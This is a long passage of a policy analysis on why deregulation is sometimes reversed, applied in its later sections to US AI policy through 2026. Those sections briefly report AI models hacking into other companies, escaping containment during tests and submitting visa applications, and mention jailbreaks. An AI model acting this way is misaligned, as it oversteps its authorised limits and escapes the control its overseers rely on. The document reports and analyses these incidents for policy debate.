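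The index rises in the late 1970s, jumps at the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency, falls during the 2000s and climbs to very high levels in 2025. Price controls accounted for 31% of deregulation coverage in the 1970s but only about 6% in the 2020s, while standards for products and services rose from 21% to 35%. Transport deregulation is therefore a better guide to the typical deregulatory turn of its own time than to today's.

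*The Deregulation Index* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello, 2026) could provide the list of cases that a study of persistence needs, though the index can't show whether any deregulation lasted. It measures how much deregulation is going on, and it includes proposals that failed. Its model also gives zero to articles about deregulation from many years earlier. The paper publishes the data by sector, so researchers could define a turn as, say, any year in which a sector's coverage reached twice its own long-run average. They would then have to trace what happened to every turn on the list, including those they had never heard of. Fixing the rule in advance would prevent anyone from adding airlines or dropping the riders after seeing the effect on the result. The list would also cover health, housing and agriculture, which are missing from the tally above.

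A list based on news would still miss changes that newspapers didn't report. The economists also built a second index from about 120,000 federal rules and executive orders issued since 1995, which would catch many of those changes. The two indexes correlate most strongly, at 0.80, when the second lags the news index by eleven months. But an agency can leave jobs unfilled or bring fewer cases without issuing a rule, so even the second index could miss a decline like the EPA's after 2011.

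## Why were some turns reversed while others lasted?

In 2010 Germany and Sweden both loosened their limits on nuclear power. Germany restored its limits the next year, but Sweden's law is still in force. Possible reasons for such differences include the strength of interest groups, disasters, court rulings, the type of legal instrument used, and how much the reform changes the industry. Much of the research on these factors was done to explain why new government programs survive, so applying it to deregulation takes some adjustment.

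### Groups that gain from a policy

A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, yet some orders stay in force under presidents who openly oppose them. Political scientist David Foster's *Persistent Unilateral Action* explains this with a mathematical model of two rival interest groups, one on the left and one on the right.

Policies lie on a line, with the existing policy at 0 and more left-wing policies below it. Each group spends its whole budget pulling Congress and the president toward its side. In the first stage, the president leans left and Congress leans right. If Congress passes no law, the president can act alone but move policy only a limited distance. In the second stage, a right-leaning president who agrees with Congress takes office, and the groups spend again. By then the first policy has made the group it favored richer and the other poorer, which is the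 policy feedback.

In Foster's example of the model, Congress starts at 1, the first president is at −1, and the right-leaning group has a budget of 2. The president can move policy half a unit without Congress. Suppose the left-leaning group has a budget of 3. It outspends its rival by 1, which pulls Congress from 1 to 0. Congress is then content with the existing policy of 0 and passes nothing, so the president moves policy to −0.5 alone. Without feedback, the next government also prefers 0 and cancels the change. But if the new policy adds half a unit to the left-leaning group's budget and takes half a unit from its rival's, the gap grows to 2 and pulls the new government to −1, so it extends a policy it opposed when it took office.

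With a budget of 4, the left-leaning group could have pulled Congress to −1 in the first stage and won a law. It could then have defended that law in the second stage, even without feedback. The model therefore has four possible outcomes.

| | Group starts weak | Group starts strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback | President acts alone, and a successor reverses it | Congress passes a law, and it lasts |
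| Strong feedback | President acts alone, and it lasts | Congress passes a law, and it lasts |

Foster's example of weak feedback is the rule on foreign aid and abortion, which has changed every time the White House switched parties. The example of strong feedback is cannabis. In 2009 Barack Obama's Justice Department said it would not give priority to prosecuting people who used or sold cannabis for medical purposes. Colorado and Washington voted to legalize recreational use in 2012. The department could have sued to block their laws or sent in federal agents, but it left most enforcement to the states.

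Legal marijuana sellers soon brought jobs and tax revenue, and spending on lobbying for legalization rose sharply. In January 2018 Donald Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew the Obama policy. Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican who had not favored legalization in 2012, then held up 20 nominees to the Justice Department over three months until he got a promise that the department would leave his state's marijuana industry alone. Two years after Sessions's announcement, federal enforcement had apparently not resumed.

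The cannabis policy was a deregulatory turn, and it created an industry with a strong interest in defending it. Other deregulation often does the same, but the industry's defense can weaken. Thrift owners fought tighter rules for years, but Congress imposed them in 1989, after many thrifts had failed. The banks that grew through mergers after 1999 were in a much better position, since several survived the 2008 crash and bought failing rivals.

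Companies don't always want looser rules. Few in industry defend the repeal of the endangerment finding, so in Foster's model it would be easy to reverse, unless the courts make it permanent. Foster also considers backlash, in which a policy strengthens its opponents. Backlash may describe the EPA under Anne Gorsuch better than the basic model does.

The model's main weakness is that nobody can measure feedback in advance. After the fact, it is easy to say that a policy lasted because its feedback was strong.

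### Disasters and public attention

Groups too weak to win in ordinary years sometimes win after a disaster. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only specialists worry about a problem, even though it is often at its worst then. Next, a dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would pay. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. After that, the problem gets only occasional attention.

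Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority of people, arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and is no longer exciting. Many harms from deregulation fit that description. Leaking waste sites, for example, mainly hurt the people who live near them.

Downs relied on observation rather than statistics, but polls at the time fit the pattern. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reports that the share of Americans who named pollution among their biggest problems fell sharply after 1970, apparently because other issues had become more pressing. Congress still passed major laws on water pollution in 1972, drinking water in 1974 and hazardous waste in 1976, so protection can keep growing for some years after attention peaks.

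The political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined more precisely which events can start such a cycle. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, uses his definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals a danger, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will change anything.

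The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw a lot of attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. In the first months of COVID-19, Congress spent trillions of dollars on relief, testing and care but passed little that would prevent another pandemic.

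A disaster reverses deregulation only if it also makes people doubt the looser rules. People have to notice the harm, and a gradual decline in inspections rarely makes the news. They also need a reason to blame the looser rule. The 2008 crash gave them one for the deregulation of swaps, but much less clearly for the end of Glass–Steagall. A long gap between the rule change and the harm makes blame harder to assign because other possible causes have more time to appear. Schroeder (2009) argues that the public can defeat special interests only if a broad part of it feels great urgency and stays mobilized, which is hard to sustain while experts argue about what caused the harm.

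Germany and Sweden show how much other factors can matter. The Fukushima accident happened nine months after Sweden voted to let companies replace reactors and about three months after Germany's extension took effect. The accident had nothing to do with either law. Germany's extension was keeping old reactors open, and the Greens, who had helped pass the original phase-out, were ready to campaign for its return. In Sweden, nobody was building a replacement reactor. German voters could therefore remove a risk at once, whereas repealing the Swedish law would not have closed any reactors.

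A disaster can also be too cheap to change policy, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank seems to have been.

### Courts

Courts can end a deregulatory turn without a disaster or any change in public opinion. The leading American case concerned a requirement for passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seatbelts. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice Byron White (1983) described about 60 rulemaking notices in which the government had imposed, amended, dropped, reimposed and again dropped the requirement.

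The highway safety agency had a serious argument for repealing its rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in 1981. Four years earlier, it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and most owners would be able to detach them permanently. The agency concluded that carmakers might spend about $1 billion for very little extra safety. But it had never considered simply requiring airbags, which it had found effective.

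The Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation when it repeals a rule, because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgment. It rejected the carmakers' trade association's argument that judges should treat a repeal as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place.

Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, noted that the agency could still repeal the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation. The government instead brought back the requirement. A Justice Department brief describes a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, about five years after the 1977 rule would have first applied to cars.

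The duty to explain can also protect policies that people rely on. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped the Trump administration from ending an Obama program that protected immigrants from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. Chief Justice John Roberts repeated the argument that participants had started careers and businesses, bought homes and raised children while relying on the program. Foster treats this as policy feedback working through a court. Companies that invest under looser rules can make a similar argument against restoring the stricter ones.

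The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end deference to agencies added a different obstacle. Some judges and commentators doubted that the decision required courts to interpret statutes entirely afresh, but *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) says the Court has since confirmed that it does.

The end of Chevron deference affects fewer cases than it might seem. As Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) explains, deference changed the result only when judges disagreed with an agency's interpretation but found it reasonable. Congress can still give agencies explicit discretion to set standards. In September 2025, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a federal appeals court that had earlier accepted an energy regulator's interpretation as reasonable upheld it again, this time as the best interpretation.

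Where the end of deference does apply, it makes rollbacks harder to win and to reverse. King (2025), in *Chevron's demise could snarl Trump environmental agenda*, describes a proposal to drop the regulation that defines "harm" to protected wildlife. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995, and it said in its 2024 ruling that such decisions still stand. The agencies argued only that the definition did not match the best meaning of the Endangered Species Act. If the courts agreed, only Congress could bring the definition back.

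### Statutes and executive action

Brookings blames today's sharper swings on presidents' reliance on executive action. Earlier, it notes, regulation expanded under Lyndon Johnson and then Richard Nixon, while deregulation of transport and finance began under Jimmy Carter and continued under Ronald Reagan. Both parties then expected major changes to come from Congress. Now each party assumes the other will block any law, so presidents reinterpret old statutes, and their successors reinterpret them again.

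The expectation that Congress will not act can become self-fulfilling. Before the 2020 election, *The American Prospect* listed 277 policies that Joe Biden could adopt without Congress. Many environmentalists had once regarded the Clean Air Act as a poor substitute for a price on carbon. They came to value it as leverage and would have opposed trading it away, although any realistic deal would have required that.

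The twelve turns counted earlier give this argument some support. If partial restoration counts as an end, six of the seven turns that lawmakers made by statute or by a resolution under the Congressional Review Act were still in effect after four years. Only one of the other five, which relied mainly on agency rules, budget riders or management decisions, lasted that long. By ten years the difference had almost disappeared, with two of five lasting in the first group and one of three in the second. Passing a law seems to have delayed restoration more than prevented it.

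Even the four-year gap may have little to do with legal form. In Foster's model, strong groups get laws and weak groups get executive action, so laws would last longer even if both were equally easy to repeal. Foster accepts that laws are probably harder to repeal, but the model shows why a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of legal form.

The history of passive restraints is a problem for Brookings's argument because it falls in the supposedly calmer period. Gerald Ford's transportation secretary suspended the requirement in 1976, Jimmy Carter's secretary reimposed it in 1977, and Ronald Reagan's reopened the question in February 1981. Counting how often agencies reversed their predecessors' rules in each decade would test the argument better than this one case. If the rate was as high in the 1970s as it is now, that would seriously weaken the argument.

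Polarization could also be causing both the reliance on executive action and the sharper swings. If so, urging presidents to work through Congress would do little good in fields where the parties disagree. Congress can still act where they agree, as it did on nuclear licensing in 2024.

### How a reform changes an industry

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms after Congress passed them. The ones that lasted had changed which institutions held power and how companies did business. Airline deregulation, for example, did both. Once Congress abolished the board that controlled fares, airlines that wanted protection from competitors had nowhere to apply for it. Meanwhile, they had rebuilt their route networks for a competitive market.

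Other reforms left the old politics in place. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks, but the committees that granted them kept their power and soon created new ones. A 1996 farm law was meant to reduce farmers' dependence on subsidies, but Congress began passing emergency payments two years later and brought back subsidies tied to crop prices in 2002.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's quick recovery after 2021 fits this account, because the agency had survived. Restoring airline fare controls would have required a new agency and a new law, and would have disrupted every airline's business.

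Patashnik's and Foster's explanations overlap but differ on the banking laws of 1999 and 2000. Both laws enriched large banks, so feedback alone doesn't explain why Congress reversed only the 2000 law. Banks could keep trading swaps after 2010 if they met new conditions, whereas restoring Glass–Steagall would have forced them to undo their mergers. Whether a law is reversed may therefore depend more on what an industry would have to dismantle than on how much profit it would lose. This also helps explain why the effects of some executive orders outlast their cancellation.

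### Ratchet or erosion?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises leave the American government permanently larger. Its powers expand during a war or depression and shrink afterwards, but not to their old level, partly because people have become used to them. On this view, deregulation reverses only part of the expansion. Coffee is more pessimistic about protection, which he describes in his regulatory sine curve as weakening until the next crash.

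Downs took a position close to Higgs's, writing that institutions created while attention is high "almost always persist". His example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up in the 1960s to fight poverty, turned out to be a poor one. Within three years of his writing, Congress replaced the office with another agency, which it abolished in 1981, though some of the office's programs, including Head Start, survived.

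*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. It compared activity before and after each field's busiest decade. In five fields, including defense, welfare and transportation, activity was on average 66% higher after that decade than before it. Activity fell from its peak but stayed above its earlier level, as one would expect from a ratchet.

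The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The data for the 1930s cover less than seven years, while the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which inflates the later numbers. Housing shows no such rise. Its changes peaked in the 1940s, and each later decade had an average of 16% of them, compared with 17% in the 1930s. Abolishing an agency also counts as activity, so government could have shrunk in a busy decade.

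The two views are easier to reconcile if they describe different things. Agencies and their legal powers tend to survive, while their staff, budgets and enforcement gradually decline, as at the EPA. But legal powers sometimes end too, as did the separation of commercial and investment banking, which came out of the Depression and lasted 66 years.

### Which causes fit best?

Harm that people could connect with the looser rule is the explanation for reversal that best fits the cases. Such harm preceded the restoration of rules for thrifts and swaps, and a scandal had a similar effect at Gorsuch's EPA. Germany's reversal fits less neatly because the accident that preceded it happened in another country. None of the three turns that lasted twenty years led to a disaster that most people blamed on it. Corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor came close to causing one, but no radiation leaked into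 the surrounding area.

The second most important factor is how much companies had built around the looser rule, and whether an agency was still there to enforce a stricter one. This explains the airlines and the merged banks well, but not the 2018 banking law, which lasted even though the Federal Reserve kept its supervisors and much of its power. The strength of interest groups ranks slightly lower, because banks were powerful both when they won and when they lost. The type of legal instrument ranks fourth, since it seems to matter mainly in the first few years. Courts rank last because, although they blocked many of the rollbacks of 2017 to 2020, none of the five fully restored protections in the tally returned mainly because of a ruling. They could well rank higher in future, now that they no longer have to defer to agencies' interpretations of the law.

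This order is tentative, partly because hindsight affects the judgments behind it. The link between the 2008 crash and the end of Glass–Steagall might look stronger today if Congress had restored the law. There are also only twelve turns to compare, while five causes can combine in 32 ways even if each is simply present or absent. The causes tend to occur together, since a powerful industry is more likely to win a statute and then to invest heavily under it. The same twelve turns could also support a ranking that puts statutes or interest groups first.

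## How much of the 2025 retreat on AI had been reversed by December 2026?

The federal government began to reverse its retreat on AI in the spring of 2026, about fifteen months after the retreat started, mainly because of one new model's capabilities. By December, officials were again examining some models before release, but no federal law or general rule required developers to allow this.

### What Washington gave up

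Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government (Fortune, 2026). The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry. The requirement gave officials no power to stop a release, and much of the rest of Biden's policy depended on voluntary commitments. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

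Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending that duty. The AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department body that tested models, survived. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon afterwards, and the administration later restructured it and removed "safety" from its name.

To restore all this, the government would need only a reporting duty and a working institute to read the reports. That may not be enough for the models of 2026, which can do far more damage than those of 2023.

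### The model that changed the policy

In the spring of 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The Week's *AI* lists the model first among three causes of the White House's change of course.

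The change was uneven. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes administration officials pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. Within weeks, the White House was discussing government review of new models before release, an idea Trump's officials had mocked when Biden was president. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that on May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

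An executive order took longer. The White House invited the heads of five companies to a signing in May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump said he disliked parts of the text. The version he signed on June 2 cut the government review period from 90 days to 30, Semafor reported in *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, who was still influential from outside, had pushed for the shorter period and for keeping the process voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

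The process starts with a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive it first. Trump's order rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

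Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, see some continuity with 2023, when the Biden White House got leading developers to promise safety tests before release. They point out that the order doesn't penalize companies that refuse to take part, although those companies may find it harder to win government contracts. The order is also narrower than the old reporting duty, which covered tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons as well as hacking.

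### Why executives preferred Biden's proposals

The government went well beyond the order before anyone had set up its voluntary process. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, Fortune (2026) reported. The dispute concerned jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety restrictions. Amazon had reported a weakness of this kind. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress.

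By late June, executives at leading AI companies were telling Politico that this ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Some of the industry's billionaires had donated heavily to Trump after warning that Biden's safety policies would crush innovation.

Companies could have planned for Biden's reporting duty, but in June 2026 government and industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials stepped in. A source told Axios that a common severity scale might have avoided the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). Builders of nuclear plants faced similar uncertainty in the 1970s, when requirements changed during construction. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thought officials overreacted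 to predictable problems because they had dismissed the risks for so long.

The executives had just experienced these restrictions, while most of Biden's proposals had never taken effect, which probably made his plans look milder. The two interventions arguably protected the public better than the 2023 order did, because officials delayed one release and forced the withdrawal of another model. But both were one-off decisions, and nothing obliged the government to treat the next dangerous model the same way.

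### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, and met with companies the next day to go through it. It did not plan to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies at the meeting were not allowed to scan or photograph the document, so some were still working largely from memory in September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

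People briefed on the framework said that it covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service, and only those that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. An earlier article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open models is a large gap because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model if testers find a serious danger after its release.

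Both advocates of AI regulation and free-market critics objected to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, said a rulebook known only to the companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Another concern was that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

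Outsiders can't tell whether the framework works well because they can't check which developers took part or what the reviewers found. The final text also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

### An accord and a task force

Mythos only partly fits Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it revealed a danger without a particular group of victims. That summer's events fit better. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models, according to Fortune (2026).

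On September 13, Trump blamed new safety warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Sixteen days later he hosted technology executives at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign.

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". In it, the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", and Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In November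 the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies.

Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it mainly changed terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the government's term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first official meeting, on October 15, it gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

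The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of its leaders is building a system for them to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That could replace part of the duty Trump revoked. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and the warning did not specify a penalty.

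The summer's real break-ins led to a weaker federal response than Mythos had. The June order at least created a procedure for examining models, while the accord left the companies to supervise themselves.

### The testing center

The former AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent agency was still filling in as director in November, when ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

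By August the center had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not help outsiders judge the tests if the results stayed secret.

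### Congress and the states

Congress had no comprehensive AI law to repeal in 2025 and had not passed one by December 2026, so the main fight over statutes was about state laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December Trump tried something similar by executive order, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them with a national framework that would not create a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not passed it.

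Meanwhile, three large states adopted rules for frontier models.

| State law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

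Only California's law was in force by December 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York had opened registration for developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state. The fines are small relative to the developers' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

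In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published two weeks later, lists 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans in the House, and 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate, with a few seats undecided.

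Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if Democrats won every undecided seat, they would need at least 24 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans want new rules. Before the election, Republican senator John Thune was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Neither bill had become law by December, and the new members do not take their seats until January 2027.

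### Europe and Britain

The European Union kept its AI Act but proposed to postpone some of it. The act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and, for the most powerful models, include safety testing and incident reporting (Aletihad, 2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products. It also wanted to drop companies' duty to ensure their staff understand the AI they use. Earlier that year it had abandoned a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. Britain has no AI bill, and although its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, companies take part voluntarily. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but the prime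 minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

### The grades

The table applies the three grades from the earlier tally to the American retreat.

| What Washington loosened or attacked in 2025 | Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
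| Federal backing for voluntary safety promises | Voluntary agreement | Testing agreements in May 2026, accord in September | Restored |
| Independent testing of models | Staffing and mission of an agency | Center without a permanent director, no longer publishing results | Not restored |
| Duty to share safety test results | Executive order | Voluntary access before release; binding incident reports in California | Partly restored |
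| State AI laws, through the proposed ten-year ban | Statute | Ban removed before the bill passed | Restored |
| State AI laws, through lawsuits and withheld funds | Executive order | Order still in place, as is California's law | Not restored |

The ban on state laws, like the budget riders of 1995, counts as restored because it barely got started. Leaving it out would be just as reasonable. Only one of the four remaining items would then be fully restored, and it consists of promises that companies can drop.

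The duty to share test results was the hardest to grade. California's law is in some ways stronger than the duty Trump revoked, because companies have to publish their safety frameworks, and a developer that changes its practices for California has probably changed them for everyone. But it does not give federal experts with access to classified information a right to see test results. The June order lets them examine models directly, but only if the developer agrees. Together these measures do much of what the 2023 order did, though the federal one does not cover developers of open models.

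By December 2026, attention to AI safety had recovered much further than binding duties had. Going by White House announcements, the retreat ended in June 2026, after less than seventeen months. But it was still under way in December, after more than twenty-two months, when measured by general federal duties that developers can't refuse. The only binding state duties in force for frontier developers at that point were California's, signed into law in September 2025, months before Mythos changed minds in Washington.

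## Do the historical rates carry over to AI?

Whether the historical rates carry over depends a good deal on which field AI most resembles. In the earlier tally, all three environmental turns had at least partly ended four years after they began, compared with one of two in nuclear regulation, one of three in internet regulation and none of four in finance. These groups are too small to give each field its own rate, but they suggest that a forecast can change a lot with the choice of reference class.

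AI has something in common with each field. Legally, it is closest to the internet of the 1990s, when the federal government had few rules to remove. Public opinion on AI looks more like opinion on pollution in the early 1980s, before the parties divided over it. The AI industry is as rich as banking. An accident could suddenly change the politics of AI, as accidents did for nuclear power.

Voluntary testing and California's law have already restored part of what the federal government gave up in 2025. It is still unclear when, if ever, frontier developers will face a binding, general federal requirement.

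### Reasons to expect a faster return

Alarming incidents are far more frequent in AI than meltdowns are in nuclear power or crises are in banking. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before August 24, 2026. It also reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May, and cites an Axios report that companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by frontier models.

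Harm led governments to reverse earlier deregulation mainly when people could blame the looser rules for the harm, and that link is weak for AI. Joe Biden's reporting duty would have given officials test results, but it wouldn't obviously have stopped a model from escaping during a test. In September the Senate blocked a bill requiring developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The vote came about two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The incidents raise the estimate, but by less than one would expect from their number.

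Public support for rules is broad. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% favored safety guardrails. But such agreement can disappear quickly. CSIS notes that in 2015 about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Three years later, 64% of Republicans believed social media platforms favored liberal views.

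Lawmakers may also respond to voters by acting on something other than frontier models. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. The clearest results concerned data centers, with 40 of 41 local ballot measures going against the industry. Congress could satisfy many of these voters with a law on electricity bills, without regulating frontier models.

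State laws give Congress text to copy and give companies a reason to want a single national law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had passed. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would set uniform standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

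Passing a national law could require overriding the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from two of the bill's sponsors that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The ban on internet taxes also began as a three-year measure, in 1998, and is now permanent. State laws make a federal statute more likely, but not necessarily a strong one, and a weak statute that overrode them could leave people with less protection than before.

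Leading developers now ask for federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals eight days apart, and Anthropic called for a testing regime like the one for aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal went into far more detail about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger or who would measure it.

Companies have changed their minds about regulation before. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. But developers in 2026 have seen officials delay a release and force a model off the market without written rules. That gives them a more lasting reason to want written rules, so their support should raise the estimate moderately, at least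 for rules they find acceptable.

### Reasons to expect a slower return

The lack of a federal AI statute probably lowers the estimate more than anything else. After 2021, officials could revive the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and tighten car emission limits under existing laws. AI has no equivalent law, and bills move slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Ragusa's finding that new laws pass more often than straight repeals slightly offsets this.

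Courts make it harder for a president to regulate AI without Congress. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report to the government. A president who used it to require testing would have to persuade judges that the best reading of the law allows this, because judges no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Companies might choose not to sue, however. The obstacle matters most if a president who wants strict rules takes office in 2029 and can't get them through Congress.

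Opponents of AI regulation can cite rivalry with China against almost any rule. Banks have used a milder version of this argument, and the European Commission has postponed capital rules because other countries delayed theirs. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the AI version the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief depends on the assumptions that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that moving faster makes the country safer.

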